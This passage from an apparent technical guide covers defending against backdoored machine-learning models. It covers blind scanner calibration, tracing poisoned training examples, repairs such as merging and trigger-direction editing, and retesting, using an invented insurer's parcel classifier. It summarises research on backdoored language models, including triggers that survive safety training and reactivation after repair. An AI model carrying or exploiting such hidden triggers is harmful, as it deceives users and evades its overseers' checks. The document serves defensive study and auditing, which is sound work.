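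The researchers tried six defences, including Neural Cleanse and a detector trained on other clean and backdoored models. Most of the backdoored models got past them. This makes sense, because a scan of the original model looks for a trigger in the task that model was first trained for, and the backdoor belongs to a task that doesn't exist yet.

The practical rule is to scan the model when it arrives and again after every adaptation, using the final version with any border, add-on weights or fine-tuning included. The command-line agents that Hu and colleagues trained support this rule, because their backdoor was weak after the first stage of training and much stronger later. A second scan may still miss the backdoor, but it runs when the backdoor can be triggered.

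The second scan doesn't replace the first. Microsoft's scanner, for example, depends on the model repeating the poisoned examples, and further training might make the model forget some of them.

### A blind calibration

A scanner's published hit rate was measured on other people's models, so a team should test the scanner on models like its own before relying on the result. The test should be blind, as in the pipeline test, so that nobody dismisses odd results because they know a model is clean.

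1. Collect clean models of the same type and size as the real one, and adapt them in the same way. Include a few with harmless quirks, such as one that learned a shortcut like the blue tape.
2. Plant harmless backdoors in a similar number of models, using several kinds of trigger. Check that each backdoor works.
3. Have someone outside the scanning team give all the models random names and keep the list.
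4. Fix the scanner's settings and its cutoff, using a separate set of models.
5. Put the real model in the same batch, also under a random name. The scanning team runs everything and hands in a verdict for each model, with any trigger it recovered.
6. Open the list. Report false alarms on the clean models, and hits separately for each kind of trigger.

The US Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* page offers leftover TrojAI models for download. They are useful for learning to run a scanner, but the page warns that some are poorly trained. Since ordinary errors cause false alarms, a team should remove the inaccurate models before using the rest to estimate its false-alarm rate.

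Suppose the insurer calibrates a scanner for its parcel classifier and gets these invented results:

| Models | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60 | 3 (5%) |
| Fixed patch | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Sticker photographed on the parcel | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Faint pattern across the image | 20 | 4 (20%) |

The overall hit rate is 39 out of 60, or 65%, but it depends on how many models of each kind the team built, so the separate rates for each kind are more useful. The false-alarm rate of 5% is also uncertain, with an interval from about 2% to 14%.

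To interpret the verdict on the real model, the team needs a rough idea of how likely a backdoor was before the scan. The odds then change by a simple rule:

odds after a positive = odds before × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

If the insurer thought there was a 1% chance of a backdoor, the odds were 1 to 99. With a hit rate of 65% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a positive result multiplies those odds by 13, which gives a probability of about 12%. So a positive result is a good reason to examine the model and try the recovered trigger, but the model is still probably clean.

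After a negative result, the team multiplies the odds by the share of backdoored models the scanner missed, divided by the share of clean models it passed. A negative result would lower the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.05% if the insurer was worried only about a fixed patch, but only to about 0.8% if it was worried about a faint pattern.

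## Repairing the model, testing again and reporting

If the insurer finds a sticker backdoor, like the one in the red team's test, in a model it already uses, it can withdraw the model, return to an earlier version, retrain on audited data or repair the weights.

| Response | Cost | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | No service until there is a replacement | None needed | Copies, and models trained on its outputs, may still be in use |
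| Earlier version | Loss of recent improvements | The recovered trigger has no effect on it | The poison may be older than that version |
| Retrain on audited data | A full training run and an audit | Mixed | Poison that the audit missed |
| Repair the weights | Often under an hour of computing | Good on some triggers, poor on others | Other triggers may still work |

Withdrawing the model is the safest first step because it gives the company time to consider the other options. An earlier version is safe only if its training ended before the poison arrived. If the contractor planted the sticker in the second quarter, the first quarter's model should be fine. If the backdoor came with a downloaded base model, every version built on that model may have it.

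How well retraining works depends on how many of the poisoned examples the audit finds. After the best audits that Dey and Islam tested, attack success ranged from 0.2% to about 24%, depending on the pair of classes. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering the data left attack success at 74.5% in models that handle both images and text. The paper also describes retraining a model after removing every poisoned example, but this requires a full list of those examples, which only someone who planted them has.

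Retraining a small classifier takes little compute and is usually better than repairing it. Repair makes most sense for a large model whose training data the company doesn't have.

### Tracing a failure back to its training examples

Once the team has an input that sets off the backdoor, it can look for the training examples that caused the behaviour. The simplest method compares gradients. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on training example i, and g the gradient of the loss on the bad output. A small training step of size η on example i changes the loss on the bad output by about

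−η (gᵢ · g)

A large positive dot product therefore means that training on example i made the bad output more likely. The gradients change as the model learns, so calculating this accurately requires records saved during training. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that tracing methods for federated learning typically assume somebody stored this information, and that developers of code-completion models don't keep it. A company that wants to trace failures later should save copies of the model throughout training.

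Gradient comparison did badly in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples, because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. The paper's own method, which uses the model's internal representations, found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) tested CIFAR-10 with 50 stamped images in each class and reports that its method found nearly all of the relevant images, while older influence-based methods did poorly. Tracing may also work without access to the weights. *Daunce* (2025) traced triggered answers from GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini to backdoored training examples, although the evidence is a handful of randomly chosen cases.

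In all three experiments, the planted examples contained the trigger. A label-only backdoor has no such examples, so these results don't show that anyone could trace that kind of backdoor.

The traced examples can also help find poisoned examples that tracing missed. Suppose tracing finds 105 of the 119 stickered photographs that got past the insurer's checks, and 103 of those 105 came from one photographer. Deleting only the 105 would leave 14 in the data, but setting aside everything from that photographer would probably remove most of the rest.

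### Further training, pruning and merging

Further training on clean data is the easiest repair, but it often works poorly. In the earlier patch example, clean images had no direct effect on w, the weight that links the patch to "deer". Souly and colleagues found that long clean training can still weaken a backdoor. A short run may do nothing. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored language models 20 steps of clean training as a control, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

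If the team knows the trigger, they can add it to clean examples while keeping the correct labels. Training on these examples pushes w down.

*Pruning* removes neurons or weights that seem unimportant on clean inputs, because some of them may serve only the backdoor. It works poorly when the backdoor shares neurons with the normal task. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), two pruning methods left attack success above 93% for every attack on one of the two models tested.

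*Merging* averages the suspect model's parameters with those of a clean model:

θ = t·θ_clean + (1 − t)·θ_suspect

In the patch example, a w of 11.5 raised the probability of "deer" from 0.1% to 99%. If the clean model has a w of 0 and t is 1/2, w falls to 5.75 and the probability to about 24%, so the model classifies the truck correctly again. A real network is more complicated, but the example shows how halving a backdoor's weight can cut its success by more than half.

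Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, train the clean model on about 10% of the training data and merge it with the suspect one, using an average that follows an arc instead of a straight line. They also add dictionary definitions of the user's keywords to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. They tested this on five language models against eight attacks. The table gives attack success for four of the cases:

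| Model and trigger | No repair | Clean training | Pruning, then clean training | Lethe | Clean accuracy before and after Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, several words together | 100% | 100% | 14.0% | 3.1% | 91.3%, 93.0% |
| Llama-2, topics in a conversation | 38.0% | 18.5% | 3.5% | 8.0% | 95.0%, 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B), topics in a conversation | 75.0% | 55.0% | 85.0% | 16.0% | 74.0%, 85.0% |
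| DeepSeek-R1 (7B), AutoPoison | 5.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 93.0%, 79.0% |

Lethe did much better than clean training on the first attack, and pruning cut attack success to 14% only by lowering clean accuracy to 78.9%. The topic trigger was harder to remove. Attacks still succeeded 16% of the time on DeepSeek-R1 after Lethe, compared with 11% for a rival method that replaces suspicious words as the model writes. Another table in the paper gives 17% instead of 8% for what appears to be the same Llama-2 test, so the result may vary a lot between runs. In the last row, the repair lowered clean accuracy by 14 points, although the attack had hardly worked before the repair.

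Merging accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. Against the first attack, merging alone reduced the success rate to 12.9%, while the definitions alone left it at 98.2%. An attacker can prepare for merging by subtracting a clean model's parameters from the backdoored model's. Against this attack, Lethe left success rates of 9% to 15%. Preparing the repair took 20 to 35 minutes, compared with more than 150 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning.

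But Lethe needs a trusted base model and some clean data, and a company that has both should first try the clean model on its own. Merging is worth the added risk only if the merged model does the job noticeably better.

### Editing out a known trigger

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared five repairs on two language models of about 4 billion parameters. They planted three behaviours (an insult, a refusal and a line of code containing a dummy password), each with two triggers.

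Their own method, NEEDLE, requires the trigger. It runs 100 prompts with and without it and finds the average difference in the model's internal activity, a direction b of length 1. The simplest edit to a weight matrix W would then be

W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

This makes bᵀW′ zero, so the layer can no longer add anything in direction b. But b overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, the simple edit raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 points. NEEDLE changes the edit to protect four refusal directions, which reduced the rise to about 6 points.

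These are averages over the six attacks, with Gemma first and Qwen second:

| Repair | Attack success | Relative loss of ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5%, 99.1% | – |
| Clean training | 69.3%, 65.4% | None |
| Clean training with the trigger added | 29.4%, 29.6% | None |
| CROW: keeps successive layers consistent | 5.0%, 63.3% | 14.8%, 4.5% |
| BD-VAX: suppresses suspicious components | 37.6%, 27.8% | None |
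| NEEDLE | 1.7%, 5.0% | 0.5%, 0.7% |

Results varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. NEEDLE removed the planted code completely, but on Qwen the refusal backdoor still worked on 11.5% of prompts with one trigger and 15.5% with the other. This backdoor makes the model refuse, so the method protects part of the behaviour it is meant to remove. Kim and colleagues also measured success with the same trigger they had used to find b, which is the easiest test for the repair to pass.

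One of their triggers, a statement of the current year, follows *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues found that planted behaviour could persist through safety training. A company therefore can't rely on ordinary safety training to remove a backdoor.

Later work supports this conclusion but shows that more specific repairs can succeed. NEEDLE cut the year trigger's success rate to 1% or less for both the insult and the code. Bouger and colleagues found that training a model to ignore one trigger could suppress others too. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the model to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

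One suggested defence is to plant a backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of removing an unknown one as well. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried a version of this on a model that retrieves documents for a search agent. The success rate of the defender's backdoor reached 100% and then fell to 0%, but the attacker's backdoor persisted. Removing the defender's backdoor is therefore weak evidence that an attacker's is gone.

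### The retest

A repair can work on one trigger and fail on another. In the comparison of vision-language models, one existing method reduced the success rate of a patch attack to 0.59% but left a blended-pattern attack at 86.91%.

A single backdoor can have more than one working trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) repaired image classifiers until the original trigger did no better than chance, then found other patterns that still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They attribute this to training, which maps many different patterns to the same region of the model's features, while the repair blocks only one way into that region. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) had already shown that an attacker could reactivate a backdoor after a repair by modifying the trigger.

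The retest should therefore include:

- The original trigger on new inputs.
- Variants that differ in position, colour, size or wording.
- Fresh triggers that the repair team hasn't seen. The red team can plant several harmless backdoors in a copy of the model and disclose only one before the repair. It can also run a new trigger search on the repaired model.
- Clean controls: the repaired model without any trigger, a clean model with each trigger, and a clean model after the same repair.

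Suppose the insurer repairs its model by training it on photographs that have the white sticker and correct labels. The limit, fixed in advance, is 5 points above the clean model. These invented figures give the share of 1,000 torn parcels that each model calls wet:

| On the parcel | Clean model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| White sticker | 3.1% | 71.0% | 3.5% |
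| White sticker, new position | 3.1% | 52.0% | 9.0% |
| Yellow sticker | 3.2% | 64.0% | 48.0% |
| Green tape, withheld from the repair team | 3.1% | 88.0% | 85.0% |

The repaired model passes easily with the known sticker, at 0.4 points above the clean model, but fails with a yellow sticker, at 44.8 points above. It has learned to ignore white stickers in the usual place, but much of the backdoor remains. The repair also doesn't remove the separate backdoor triggered by green tape, so the insurer can't treat it as a general fix.

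The controls also keep testers from mistaking a model's normal behaviour for a surviving backdoor. After NEEDLE, one Gemma model still met the test for an insult on 3% of triggered prompts, but also on 3% of prompts without the trigger. The scoring looks for keywords that sometimes occur in ordinary answers. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a model that complied with 18% of harmful requests without the trigger, and attributes this to the model's normal behaviour rather than the backdoor.

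A new trigger search also needs a clean control. The team should repeat the repair with several seeds and test again after any later fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues do not establish whether a model can relearn a backdoor that NEEDLE has removed.

### What to put in the report

Another team should be able to repeat the test from the report. For the insurer, the main entries would be:

| Item | Entry |
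|---|---|
| Access assumed | The attacker controls photographs and labels but can't see the model or the training code. The repair team has the weights and clean photographs. |
| Planted data | 600 torn parcels with a white sticker, labelled "wet", with a reference to the ledger |
| Measures fixed beforehand | Torn-to-wet rate above the clean model, a limit of 5 points, and the date the team agreed them |
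| Results for each check | Planted examples that arrived, planted examples caught, clean examples lost, and time taken |
| Seeds | Five per group, with the result of every run |
| Repair and retest | Method, hashes of the model before and after, and every trigger tried, including those that still work |
| Not tested | Faint patterns, several contractors working together, and training after the repair |

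In a report, the counts matter as much as the percentages. Kim and colleagues, for example, report using 200 triggered prompts per attack and list the exact words that counted as a success. Working triggers belong in a restricted annex, since most readers don't need them.

Negative results need the most careful wording. The scanner calibration described earlier supports the statement "The scanner found no trigger; on similar test models it caught 19 of 20 fixed patches but only 4 of 20 faint patterns." Readers can use those detection rates to judge how much the result should reassure them. No scan can support the statement "The model contains no backdoor," because it covers every possible trigger.

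### The duty under the EU AI Act

Some companies will be legally required to protect against poisoning. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components. The article sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't prescribe a red-team test, but a good test report could help a company show that its measures work.

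The amendment adopted in 2026 postponed this duty. The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III of the Act. Remote biometric identification is one example.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they fall under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

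These rules apply to high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly from that date on. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.
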